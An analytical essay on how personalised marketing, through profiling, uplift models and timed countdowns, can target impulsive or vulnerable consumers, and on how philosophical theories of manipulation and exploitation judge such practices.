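# Exploiting impulsive and vulnerable consumers through personalised persuasion

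## How personalised persuasion works and why impulsivity matters

Personalised persuasion means fitting the content, timing or form of a commercial message to what a firm knows or predicts about one person. An online shoe shop, for example, might have a customer who usually buys late at night, within minutes of opening the app, and returns many of the shoes. At 11:40 pm the app shows this customer a pair they looked at that afternoon, with a ten-minute countdown and an offer to pay next month. Another customer, who compares prices for a week before buying anything, gets the ordinary newsletter. The shop can do this without anyone there thinking of the first customer as impulsive, because its software only needs to predict that the countdown will work.

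Firms now use software to profile millions of people at a time. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict a person's traits, state or behaviour. Much of this is welcome, and *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) lists more relevant and more informative messages among the benefits. Profiling becomes a problem when it predicts a weakness. One such weakness is impulsivity, the tendency to act on an immediate urge while giving little weight to later consequences, which sellers can clearly profit from.

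### From data to message

Strycharz and Duivenvoorde divide personalised persuasion into three stages. A firm collects data about its customers, turns the data into profiles of their interests, needs and sometimes personalities, and then uses the profiles to tailor an email, a banner, the layout of a web page or a price.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has studied the data that such systems use. The staff summaries of its surveillance pricing study (FTC, 2025) draw on documents from six intermediary firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey. They list inputs such as location, purchase history, browsing, mouse movements and periods of inactivity, and the FTC's announcement of the findings adds items left unbought in an online cart. Some of the staff's hypothetical examples involve passing states of mind. In one, a visitor to a betting site lingers on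 the homepage or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab, and the site shows a pop-up of popular sporting events. In another, a shopper chooses fast delivery for infant formula, and the retailer infers that this is a rushed parent who will not look closely at prices. The staff did not accuse any firm of doing this, and some of the firms objected to the description of their tools.

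A recommender system is software that decides which products, videos or posts a person sees next. It typically scores each item, for example by the predicted chance that the person will click, watch or buy, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Websites often sell their advertising space by auction. The Markup (2023), an American news outlet that investigates technology, reports that as a page loads, an ad platform invites bids, the bidders check which categories, or "audience segments", the visitor falls into, and the winning bidder's ad fills the space, all within milliseconds. The segment in its example is "Health & Fitness::Depression".

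Firms tune these systems with A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page or message to different customers and see which works better. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde point out that when software runs the tests, a firm can find the most persuasive technique for each customer without anyone knowing what the individual changes do.

### Inferring traits from behaviour

*Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints* (2021) calls the psychological part of this "psychological profiling". The data used includes Facebook likes, playlists, phone sensor readings, people's movements and their bank transactions. Such records reveal much more about some things than others.

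Personal facts are fairly easy to infer from purchase records. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, trained deliberately simple models on 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 American Amazon customers who had also answered a survey. The only input was the list of product categories from which a person had ever bought. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored about 0.9 for gender, 0.73 for regular cigarette smoking in the household and 0.61 for diabetes in the household. Among people who lived alone and shared their account with nobody, the diabetes score rose to 0.82. That figure is uncertain, because only 61 such people reported diabetes and the researchers held back a fifth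 of the sample for testing, which leaves perhaps a dozen cases. Berke and colleagues had no evidence that Amazon makes such inferences about health, but they treat their scores as a lower bound on what large firms could infer, because those firms hold far more data.

Character is harder to infer from spending. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, matched two million bank transactions to survey answers from 2,193 users of a British money management app. For the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged only 0.15. For materialism and self-control, it averaged 0.30. People with less self-control spent a larger share of their money on bank charges. The measure of self-control was crude, since it relied on a single question about resisting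 temptation. But Tovanich and Centellegher (2021), in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, also predicted self-control and materialism better than the Big Five, using the records of 1,306 bank customers. They call such prediction "a challenging task".

A correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual self-control accounts for 9% of the variation between people, which is too little to judge an individual by. But it can help a firm target a large group. Suppose a firm with a million customers picks out the 100,000 with the lowest predicted self-control. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, that group's actual self-control averages about half a standard deviation below that of all customers. Many people in the group will have good self-control, but the firm wastes only an email on each of them. This is why Gladstone and colleagues warn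 that firms could aim gambling or smoking advertising at people low in self-control, even though the study's predictions contain a good deal of error.

### Measuring impulsivity

Psychologists treat impulsivity as a set of tendencies, and questionnaires are one of two different ways they measure it. The short form of the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale has 15 questions on poor concentration, acting without thinking and failing to plan. Another questionnaire, the UPPS, covers acting rashly in a bad mood, not thinking ahead, giving up on tasks and seeking excitement.

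The other way is to set a task. In a delay-discounting task, a person chooses repeatedly between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and the smaller reward changes with each answer. In a go/no-go task, the person must tap the screen as fast as possible when a green rectangle appears and hold back when a blue one does.

Questionnaires and tasks give different results when used to measure impulsivity. In *mPulse Mobile Sensing Model for Passive Detection of Impulsive Behavior* (2021), Wen, Sobolev and colleagues report that among 116 people, the questionnaires agreed well with one another but poorly with the tasks, as earlier research had also found. So a claim that a model "detects impulsivity" means little without knowing which measure the model predicts.

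Wen and colleagues recorded the phone calls, battery charging and screen unlocks of 26 volunteers for three weeks. From these data they predicted each day's preference for immediate rewards in a delay-discounting task, with a correlation of 0.79. They could not predict how impulsive people said they felt, where the correlation was close to zero. Of the traits measured by questionnaire, only sensation seeking could be predicted for a person whose data had not been used to build the model. Because the study tested many outcomes on only 26 people, some of the successes may be luck, and the results are only tentative evidence of what ordinary phone data can reveal. Wen and colleagues warn that someone could use such data to stimulate impulsive purchases.

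Questionnaires mostly measure impulsivity as a trait, a lasting difference between people, but it is also a state. Tseng, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Using Smartphone Sensor Data to Assess Inhibitory Control in the Wild*, start from the observation that the capacity to hold back a response fluctuates over time, and they built an app to track it through phone use. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of measures against endless scrolling on short-video platforms, notes that a stable trait needs inferring only rarely, whereas tracking context takes continuous sensing, which uses battery and computation and requires access to sensitive signals. An online shop already has some of this context in its logs, such as the hour, the speed of the clicks and a third visit to the same page.

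*Can't Stop* proposes using inferences about impulsivity to help users, with more explicit interventions for highly impulsive people and gentler ones for the rest. The review *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) lists betting transactions among the data sources for studying behavioural addictions. Gambling operators also hold these records, and could use the same prediction to limit a customer's gambling or to send a bonus that encourages it.

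### Present bias

Economists model one part of impulsivity as giving less weight to later costs. An item that gives pleasure worth 50 now and costs 70 next month is a bad buy if the later cost counts in full. A shopper who multiplies later costs by 0.6 values the purchase at 50 − 42 = +8 and buys. One who multiplies them by 0.95 values it at 50 − 66.5 = −16.5 and does not. Anyone whose multiplier is below 50/70, or about 0.71, buys.

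If asked a week ahead whether to buy the item next Friday, the 0.6 shopper says no. Both the pleasure and the bill are still in the future, so the shopper discounts both, and the sum is 30 − 42 = −12. On Friday the shopper says yes, because the pleasure is now immediate and counts in full. This extra weight on whatever happens now is called present bias, and it makes people's choices in the moment differ from their earlier plans.

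Simple impatience differs from present bias. A person who consistently cares little about next month would have agreed to the purchase a week ahead as well as on the day. They may be unwise, but the sale doesn't override any plan of theirs, whereas a present-biased shopper buys something they would have declined a week earlier. Measures often fail to separate the two. Wen and colleagues, for example, scored "present bias" as the share of choices in which someone took the smaller, sooner reward, which counts steadily impatient people along with those who reverse their decisions.

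The same arithmetic explains a fair amount of shop design. If the 0.6 shopper had to pay the 70 at the till, the purchase would feel like 50 − 70 = −20. Deferring payment turns this into +8. A countdown clock keeps the decision in the moment when the pleasure counts in full, and prevents the week's delay that would lead the same person to refuse. *Swipe, click, regret* (George and R, 2025) describes countdowns, low-stock alerts and "buy now, pay later" in similar terms. It is an opinion piece and tests nothing, but the mechanism it describes follows directly from the arithmetic.

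### Uplift

A firm that wants to find the 0.6 shopper needs no theory of discounting. It needs to know whose behaviour a message changes.

Many marketing systems use a propensity model, which scores how likely a customer is to do something, such as buy or deposit money. Uplift is the change in the chance of buying that the message itself causes. *CanniUplift* (2026), a proposal for e-commerce platforms, distinguishes predicting behaviour from estimating a causal effect. The data for estimating uplift usually come from randomised experiments, according to *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025). Firms randomly choose which customers get the message, then use a model to identify which kinds of customer responded. Without random assignment, a firm could not tell whether the message caused the sale or merely reached people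 who were about to buy.

Here are three shoppers, with invented numbers, and a message that says the offer ends in ten minutes.

| Shopper | Chance of buying without the message | Chance with the message | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Impulsive | 6% | 18% | 12 points |
| Loyal | 40% | 41% | 1 point |

A propensity model fitted to sales without the message ranks loyal shoppers far ahead of patient and impulsive ones, and hardly separates those two. Ranking by uplift, the extra sales the message causes, puts impulsive shoppers first. A thousand messages bring 120 extra sales when sent to impulsive shoppers and 10 when sent to either patient or loyal ones. A system that maximises sales therefore sends the countdown to impulsive shoppers. It can do this without labelling anyone impulsive, because it has data such as the hour of the visit, the time from opening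 the app to paying and the number of returns, which in the experiment happened to go with a large response.

The FTC staff describe a pharmacy that uses the same reasoning. It leaves regular customers out of a promotion, because they would buy anyway, and sends discount codes to infrequent buyers. Researchers have developed detailed methods for targeting coupons in this way. The method in *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) calculates how much a voucher raises each customer's chance of responding, and issues one only if the increase is large enough to justify the expected cost. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) uses 90 days of records from about 360,000 customers to estimate separately each customer's baseline inclination to buy and sensitivity to coupons. *LCM-Promo* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the smallest discount that would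 get each user to buy. *Estimating the Effect of Timing on Coupon Effectiveness* (2026) uses an uplift model to study when a coupon has the most effect.

The calculation is the same for a countdown clock or a midnight reminder as for a coupon, though a coupon at least saves the customer money.

High uplift does not prove abuse, though. A reminder that saves a forgetful person from running out of contact lenses also has high uplift. Distinguishing a purchase the customer is glad of from one the customer had planned not to make requires an account of manipulation and exploitation, which sales figures don't provide.

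### Deliberate and emergent targeting

Some firms deliberately target people's weaknesses. The Markup's *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) analyses a list of 650,000 audience segments from the advertising platform Xandr. Many are banal, but others offer advertisers people prone to depression, people who feel "easily deflated" and people who feel that they "get a raw deal out of life". According to Cracked Labs' *The Xandr File*, the telecoms company AT&T owned Xandr in 2021 and Microsoft bought it the following year. A segment on a price list shows that somebody thought the label worth selling, but not how many advertisers paid for it or whether the people in it were really depressed.

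Marketers are also interested in consumers' temporary states. According to Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, a marketing firm found in 2013 that women feel less attractive on Mondays, especially in the morning, and recommended advertising beauty products then.

The targeting in the shoe shop's countdown emerges from the pursuit of sales, so unlike deliberate targeting, it leaves no trace such as a segment name or a memo. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) argues that a model built to sell or to hold attention may come to represent depression, gambling addiction or low impulse control without anyone asking for it, because the representation improves its predictions. The paper's main example is a depressed user who engages more with sad and hopeless content. A system that maximises engagement supplies more of it, just as it would supply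 a cook with ever more specific taco recipes, and the user may get worse. The paper also pairs particular states with settings where they could do serious harm: low impulse control with in-game purchases, low mood with shopping as compensation, and the raised risk-taking of bipolar disorder with online gambling.

Strümke and colleagues suggest four checks that an auditor could run on a suspect model.

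- Does the training data contain information about the vulnerability? A model cannot extract what is not there. Given what shopping baskets and bank charges reveal, this check will clear very few commercial systems.
- Does the model treat vulnerable people differently? The auditor runs it on people with known low impulse control and on a comparison group, and sees whether it picks out many more of the former as likely buyers. Where no such labels exist for the customers in question, a second model, trained to detect low impulse control, can stand in for them.
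- Do the internal activations of a neural network separate the two groups?
- Which input features carry most weight, and would a psychologist recognise them as signs of the vulnerability?

The shoe shop would fail the comparison of groups, but so would a model that used no countdown and had correctly learned that impulsive people buy more shoes. A failure is therefore a reason to look further, but doesn't by itself show exploitation. The internal check has a similar limit, because activations may contain information that the model never uses.

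The larger gap is that Strümke and colleagues ran none of these tests on a working system. Suitable data sets do not exist, and they consider collecting labelled records of vulnerable people too dangerous to justify, so they suggest synthetic data. Outside researchers usually cannot access the commercial models either. The argument for emergent exploitation of, say, gambling addiction is strong, but it therefore rests on how optimisation works, with little direct measurement to support it.

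Related research makes this more plausible. Berke and colleagues warn advertisers about legal liability because sensitive attributes may be hidden in the variables that ad delivery systems use. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) audited TikTok's mental health recommendations by varying search framing and engagement patterns, and concluded that the algorithm blurs the line between consuming distressing content and seeking recovery. *The Users Aren't Alright* (2022) adds that two recommendations can be dangerous in combination for a person with a mental illness, and that common metrics such as click-through rate reward performance without accounting for safety.

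A regulator can order a firm to delete the segment "depression-prone", but no equivalent remedy exists when a system targets the same people based on their habits, without using such a segment.

### Fixed groups and passing situations

The older approach to consumer vulnerability is to list vulnerable groups. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, trace this approach through European consumer law, which singles out people by infirmity, age or credulity and treats everyone else as able to cope. A newer view, which the European Commission recommended in 2016, is that vulnerability depends on the situation. Susceptibility comes and goes with fatigue, debt, grief or loneliness, and the same person can be vulnerable in one setting and not in another. The definition that Strümke and colleagues use also covers "permanent or momentary" characteristics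 that make it particularly hard for a person to choose autonomously.

Helberger and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and her co-authors between dispositional vulnerability, which circumstances could trigger, and occurrent vulnerability, which circumstances have already triggered. They argue that everyone is dispositionally vulnerable online because everyone has some bias or weakness. In their view, a firm that holds a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which tactics work on a given customer, makes that customer dispositionally vulnerable even if it doesn't use the profile. They accept that experienced users are less at risk than naive ones.

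Critics of universal vulnerability reasonably object that a concept broad enough to cover everyone hides the people who need help most. A rule that treats a compulsive gambler and a mildly distractible shoe buyer alike will probably serve the gambler badly. Defining vulnerability by a list of groups has the opposite fault, because it misses the shoe buyer, a healthy adult who is neither old nor especially credulous. The shop's software found this buyer through behaviour, not group membership. At noon the buyer's weakness is only a disposition, and a countdown clock on the shoes might well have no effect, but at twenty to midnight the same clock works.

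## How exploitation is told apart from legitimate personalisation

Call the shoe shop's late-night customer, the one who sends so many shoes back, Joan. Here are five messages the shop could send her.

- A recommendation of boots that suit her taste.
- A price alert, which truthfully tells her that a pair she saved has become cheaper.
- A midnight countdown, which gives her ten minutes to buy the saved pair at a discount. The shop sends it at midnight because that is when she gives in.
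- A mass countdown, with the same clock and the same discount, which the shop sends to every customer.
- Advice to wait, which suggests that she sleep on it. The shop sends it because she is impulsive.

Both clocks are accurate, since the discount does end after ten minutes. A fake deadline would be a lie, and people can object to lies without a theory of manipulation.

Many people would dislike the midnight countdown, but few would mind the recommendation or the price alert. The use of personal data can't explain this difference, because the shop uses what it knows about Joan for every message except the mass countdown.

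### Hidden influence

One test is whether the seller's influence is hidden. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion through the example of a car dealership manager who wants the sales team to work late. The manager can argue that customers shop later in summer, so late shifts bring more commission, or can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff know what the manager wants and can refuse. Threatening to sack anyone who leaves early is coercion, which leaves the staff only one acceptable option, though they understand what is happening and still make the decision themselves. Manipulation differs from both because it interferes with a person's decision without their noticing.

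Susser and colleagues' test case is someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of this person, who gives in. The researchers don't call this manipulation, however weak the drinker's will, because the drinker could see the temptation and struggle with it. Other friends, who know that the drinker worries about gaining weight, quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, and the drinker stays sober. The researchers count this as manipulation, even though it led to a better decision, because the friends hid what they were doing.

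Nobody can know every influence on a choice, so the test is whether an influence violates assumptions that people can usually rely on. Joan assumes that a shop recommends things she might like, and tells her about lower prices, in order to sell more. The recommendation and the price alert fit that assumption. She can also see the midnight countdown, and she knows that the shop wants her money, but she will suppose that the deadline has an ordinary commercial reason, such as clearing stock. She has no reason to think that the shop started the countdown because she gives in at midnight.

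Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber who tried to log off got messages that they were, for example, $10 away from making $330. Susser and colleagues judge that this pressure was not manipulative, because it was neither hidden nor significantly targeted, but they add that it would become worrying if Uber secretly tied the earnings goal to a driver's upcoming bills. The mass countdown closely resembles the real message, and the midnight countdown closely resembles the hypothetical one. Targeting is not part of the definition of manipulation, but Susser and colleagues think it makes a hidden influence more effective, and so more worrying.

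The advice to wait is a difficult case for this view. Joan doesn't know that the shop sends it because its software has marked her as impulsive, so the shop is in the same position as the friends with the calorie articles. Yet it seems wrong to class the advice with the midnight countdown. The purpose of both messages is plain, and the shop hides only its reason for picking Joan. *Online Manipulation* describes manipulation in two ways, which give different answers about the advice. On the first, a nudge, meaning a change in how a choice is laid out that steers people without forbidding anything, is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. The advice would then not be manipulative, because it counters Joan's weakness. But Susser and colleagues also write that hiddenness is strictly the only necessary condition, and that manipulation can serve the target's interests. On that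 reading, both messages are manipulative, and something else must make the countdown worse.

### Influence that gets round reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) defines an attempt to influence people as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their ability to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering everyday influence. For example, a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice appeals to more than reason but is hardly manipulating anyone.

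By this standard, the advice to wait is clearly legitimate, since it encourages Joan to think. The price alert gives her a fact to think about, and the recommendation leaves her all week to consider the boots. The countdowns give her only ten minutes and shift her attention from whether she wants the shoes to what she is about to lose.

Sunstein discusses two appeals to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A public campaign that tells people how much money they lose by not saving energy is probably not manipulative, because they can still assess the overall effect. But after a new Federal Reserve rule, American banks urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, a costly service that the banks wanted them to opt in to. Sunstein thinks it is reasonable to call this manipulation.

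The technique alone therefore does not determine whether a countdown is exploitative. Sunstein holds that manipulation is more objectionable when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and when the attempt succeeds in bypassing deliberation. The shop profits from both countdowns, but it sends Joan hers at midnight because it expects to bypass her deliberation. The mass countdown is less manipulative because it also reaches many people who are wide awake and ignore it.

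Susser and colleagues object that how much reflection is "sufficient" is a question of value. They ask whether police who trick a kidnapper for good reason have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they should. Sunstein answers this in a footnote, where he stipulates that "sufficient" refers to how far a person reflects and leaves open whether the influence is justified. But he doesn't say how much reflection is sufficient, and two reasonable people could set different amounts for a shoe shop.

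Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as presumptively wrong but sometimes right, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. The abstract of its first chapter, *Defining Manipulation*, describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Asking whether influence respects this capacity, rather than whether it engages it, helps to distinguish the countdowns. Their wording is identical and calls for equally little thought, but the shop chose the hour of the midnight countdown because Joan's judgement is weakest then, which is hard to describe as respecting her judgement.

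### Faulty states of mind and careless senders

The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses on the state of mind a manipulator tries to produce. As Susser and colleagues summarise his theory, beliefs should ideally be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator pushes one of these "psychological levers" away from its ideal setting.

If Joan misses the discount, she loses perhaps £8, so a ticking clock that makes this feel like an emergency produces an emotion that does not suit the situation. The advice to wait also acts on her emotions, but it moves her back towards calm. The price alert gives her a true belief, and a good recommendation points her towards something she has reason to want. But both countdowns affect the same emotion in the same way, so Noggle's theory offers little reason to treat them differently.

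It also matters whose ideals count. Noggle uses the manipulator's own, so a marketing manager who sincerely believed that quick decisions are good decisions would not be manipulating Joan. The philosopher Anne Barnhill avoids this problem by using ideals that are objectively in the target's self-interest, but then somebody has to decide what Joan's interests are. Another objection to Barnhill's account, from Sunstein, is that a dealer can manipulate a customer into buying a car that the customer ends up enjoying.

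Sunstein, Susser and colleagues, and Zardiashvili (2024) in *Power and dignity*, a thesis on behavioural advertising in the European Union, all hold that manipulation must be intentional. This requirement is hard to apply when software picks the messages. If an optimiser found by itself that countdown clocks sell shoes to Joan at midnight, nobody at the shop intended to use her weakness. The managers did intend to send whatever raised sales, and once they have seen a report on who buys when, continuing is a deliberate choice. But managers who never look at such a report would not count as manipulating anyone, which gives them a reason not to look.

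Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, avoids this problem by defining manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons for it. Manipulators often hide what they do, but they don't have to. A shop that lets a sales-maximising program choose Joan's messages is careless in this sense, even if nobody plotted against her.

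However, the same program may also have chosen the price alert, and would have sent the midnight countdown instead if it had predicted more sales from it. Klenk's definition therefore applies more to how a shop picks its messages than to the messages themselves, and a good deal of ordinary selling could count as manipulation. Even the advice to wait is careless under this definition if the shop sends it only to save on return postage. A shop could address this problem by giving the customer's reasons some weight in the choice, for example by blocking any kind of message that mostly brings in orders that customers later return.

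In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue against Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, meaning able to govern their own choices. They hold that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Joan might buy the shoes in the last minute of the countdown for reasons she would still stand by the next morning. The shop would have treated her no better, but a critic who says it took away her autonomy would need evidence beyond the countdown itself.

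### Unfair advantage

The theories of manipulation are mainly about how a message works on the mind. But much of the unease about the midnight countdown is about exploitation, because the shop makes money from a customer's weakness.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Exploitation* (1996) starts from the idea that to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, even though they may agree to the deal and gain from it. Wertheimer measures fairness by the price that a competitive market would produce. By that measure Joan has no complaint, because the midnight price is lower than the daytime one. But the shop gained a sale that it would not otherwise have made, and in the morning Joan is bothered by having bought shoes she didn't want, even at a fair price.

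Robert Goodin's 1987 account fits the case better. He argues that people exploit others when they play for advantage where doing so is out of place, for instance against somebody who is no match for them. Hard bargaining between two shoe wholesalers is legitimate, but it becomes exploitation when the customer can't follow the figures. Joan can follow figures, but she is up against a shop that has tested its messages on thousands of people and knows her habits better than she does. The shop may also draw on data from outside its own records. *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* (Martin, 2022) describes how data aggregators pool consumer data and mine it for potential weaknesses such as financial distress.

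George Brenkert brought exploitation into marketing ethics with *Marketing and the Vulnerable* (1998). He counts among the vulnerable people whose own characteristics leave them unable to resist ordinary temptations, and argues that marketers treat them unfairly by targeting them to profit from that vulnerability. This explains the difference between the midnight countdown and the advice to wait better than hiddenness does. The shop uses the same knowledge of the customer's weakness in both cases, but it profits from that weakness only when it uses the countdown.

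Even a countdown sent to every customer can take advantage of impulsive ones. Take the same invented uplift as before, with purchases rising by 12 percentage points among impulsive shoppers and 1 point among everyone else. If the shop sends the countdown to 1,000 customers, 200 of them impulsive, it gains 24 extra sales from the impulsive customers and 8 from the rest. Three-quarters of the extra sales therefore come from the people Brenkert worries about, although the shop didn't target them. The shop can say that it treats all its customers alike until it sees these figures and learns that the campaign relies mostly on the weakness of impulsive customers.

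### Whether disclosure helps

Suppose the shop adds a line under Joan's clock: "You are seeing this now because you often buy at midnight." The theories disagree most about this case.

| What is wrong with an influence | Midnight countdown | With the added line | Mass countdown | Advice to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulative | No longer manipulative | Probably acceptable | Manipulative on the stricter reading |
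| It gets round reflection (Sunstein) | Manipulative | Still open to objection | Mildly manipulative | Acceptable |
| It produces a faulty state of mind (Noggle) | Manipulative | Manipulative if the urgency survives | Manipulative | Acceptable |
| The sender doesn't care about reasons (Klenk) | Manipulative | Manipulative if the shop still doesn't care | Depends on why the shop chose it | Depends on why the shop sends it |
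| It takes unfair advantage (Goodin, Brenkert) | Exploitative | Still exploitative | Depends on what the shop knows | Acceptable |

Susser and colleagues argue that an influence stops being manipulation once people learn of it, because they can then weigh it like any other fact. In their view, an open temptation is coercion if people cannot resist it, and if they can resist but don't, they have acted for bad reasons. The claim about coercion is hard to accept, because a threat of dismissal takes away the acceptable alternatives, whereas Joan could put her phone down and lose only a small discount. The obstacle is in her, as one would expect if the shop were using a weakness.

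Sunstein holds that consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot. The American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) gives the example of an author who tells people how sad and distressed the author will be if they don't like the book. The author hides nothing, but doesn't respect their capacity to choose for themselves. Noggle's example of open manipulation is Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to make a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, relapse to beat the colleague to a promotion. Susser and colleagues deny that Noggle's and Gorin's cases are manipulation. They may be right about the word, but Gorin's employee still behaves abominably, and announcing the plan doesn't make it any better, so openness can't be all that the shop owes Joan.

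Much also depends on what the shop discloses. Zardiashvili writes that a manipulator may hide the stimulus itself, the manipulator's own role or intentions, or the psychological mechanism. Joan can already see the clock and guess at the motive. She learns about the mechanism from the added line. She would not learn about it from a label saying "personalised for you", and still less from a paragraph in a privacy policy she accepted two years ago.

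The shop could test how much its secrecy matters by sending the countdown with the added line to a random half of its midnight buyers. If the extra sales vanished in that half, they had depended on customers not knowing why they got the message. If the extra sales remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because people can understand why something tempts them and still give in.

Consent does more than disclosure to make personalised persuasion legitimate. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him quit. Joan could likewise ask the shop for midnight deals because she enjoys the thrill. The shop would then have a good defence against its critics, provided she asked at a calmer hour and can easily change her mind.

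### The defence of persuasive advertising

Shops have always tried to make people want things, and an objection to the midnight countdown shouldn't condemn all of that. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that if producers create the wants that their products satisfy, those wants can't be urgent. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants, beyond the most basic, from others. Nobody is born wanting to read novels, for example, but that doesn't make literature less valuable. Hayek was right about this, and his reply is a good defence of the recommendation. Joan may never have thought of owning such boots until the shop showed her a pair, and she may still love them for years.

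The philosopher Robert Arrington took up Hayek's point in 1982, arguing that a desire that began with an advertisement can still be a person's own if the person accepts it on reflection, which he thought people usually do. He also argued that advertisers generally don't control their customers, because they mostly appeal to desires people already have. Roger Crisp replied in 1987 that accepting the desire is not enough, because people may disown it when they learn how it came about. Crisp thought most of us have a standing wish not to be manipulated without our knowledge and for no good reason.

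Hayek's reply doesn't apply to the midnight countdown, because the countdown doesn't create a want. Joan had already saved the shoes that afternoon, so her complaint would be about the shop's timing. If she wears them all winter, Arrington can fairly say that she accepts the desire she acted on. Crisp can still ask whether she accepts that the shop waited until midnight to act on that desire. Some customers wouldn't mind and others would be furious, and the shop doesn't know how Joan would react unless it tells her that it waited.

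Sebastian Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, argues that personalised advertising threatens autonomy no more than generic advertising does. In one of Holmen's examples, a shop assistant has noticed that a customer always buys shoes with laces. When the customer picks a pair that comes without any, the assistant brings out a selection. The assistant has predicted a preference without asking for consent, and has plainly done nothing wrong. Holmen also argues that personalised advertisements do not take away options, since an offer of one shampoo stops nobody from buying another.

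These are good arguments for the recommendation, but they support the midnight countdown less well, because the assistant with the laces predicts what the customer wants. The same assistant might notice that the customer sometimes comes in drunk on a Friday, and hold back the expensive boots until then. This would also be a prediction about one customer and would remove no options, but it would be shabby. If personalised and generic advertising really are on a par, the mass countdown may deserve more criticism than it usually gets.

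Advertisers can also appeal to convention, since everyone knows what advertisements are for. Sunstein accepts that many advertisements do not appeal to reflection at all, but thinks it would be "a bit inhuman" to try to rid life of manipulation altogether. Convention is a reasonable defence of a countdown shown to everyone, because people know about sales, but they are less likely to know about a clock that a shop has set to their own habits. If everybody came to expect such clocks, the midnight countdown would no longer defeat any reliable assumption, and Susser and colleagues would have less to object to. It would be odd for the practice to become acceptable just because people expected it, which counts in favour of the theories that don't depend on concealment.

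### Who says what Joan's interests are?

Joan is an adult who likes shoes, and at midnight she wants this pair. Anyone who objects on her behalf risks being accused of paternalism, of overriding her judgement for her own good.

The classic argument against paternalism, which Sunstein traces to John Stuart Mill and Hayek, is that people know their own situation and tastes better than outsiders do. In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), he uses it against manipulation, which he says, like lying and paternalistic coercion, replaces people's choices about their own lives with those of outsiders who lack critical information. The shop is such an outsider because it knows when Joan buys but not that her rent is due on Friday.

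A shop that doesn't send the countdown doesn't override anyone's choice either, since Joan can still buy the shoes at midnight if she likes. The charge of paternalism is stronger against a law that bans such messages, because a ban would also deprive people of offers they might have enjoyed. In a chapter summary on the right not to be manipulated, Sunstein accepts that a general legal right would risk being vague and too broad. He suggests starting with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money.

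But respecting Joan's own judgement doesn't settle everything, because her judgements conflict. Last week she planned to buy no more shoes this month, but tonight, influenced by present bias, she wants a pair. Critics of the countdown propose to use her own standards, as shown by her earlier plans, returns and regrets. That is more respectful than telling her what a sensible woman would buy, but it depends on how good this evidence is.

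A consumer's earlier plans are a useful guide, particularly when she has made them explicit, for example by setting a monthly budget in an app, but they are not always wiser than her later impulses. Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a lawyer who has spent years in a career she chose to please her parents, when she truly wants to be a painter. Brown uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people have without reflection, and second-order desires, which they endorse when they do reflect. On that view, a wish doesn't take priority just because it came first. If Joan vowed to buy no shoes because of a mean remark by her sister, and then bought a pair at midnight, the purchase might be more authentic than the vow.

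Returns are stronger evidence of regret, but people return shoes for many reasons, presumably most often because they don't fit. The shop can account for this by comparing Joan's return rates for orders placed at different times of day. Suppose she sends back 70% of what she orders after eleven at night and 25% of what she orders by day. If the shoes are of similar kinds, poor fit should affect both rates equally, so the gap suggests that she changes her mind more often about the night-time orders. Return rates also understate regret, because people keep some things they regret buying when sending them back is a nuisance.

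Regret is an unreliable sign of exploitation, because a customer may regret a sensible purchase after losing her job the following week. Sunstein describes a narrower feeling, a justified sense of betrayal afterwards, as a frequent mark of manipulation. A customer who thinks "they waited until I was tired" has a complaint against the shop, which she would not have if she only thought "I shouldn't have bought those shoes."

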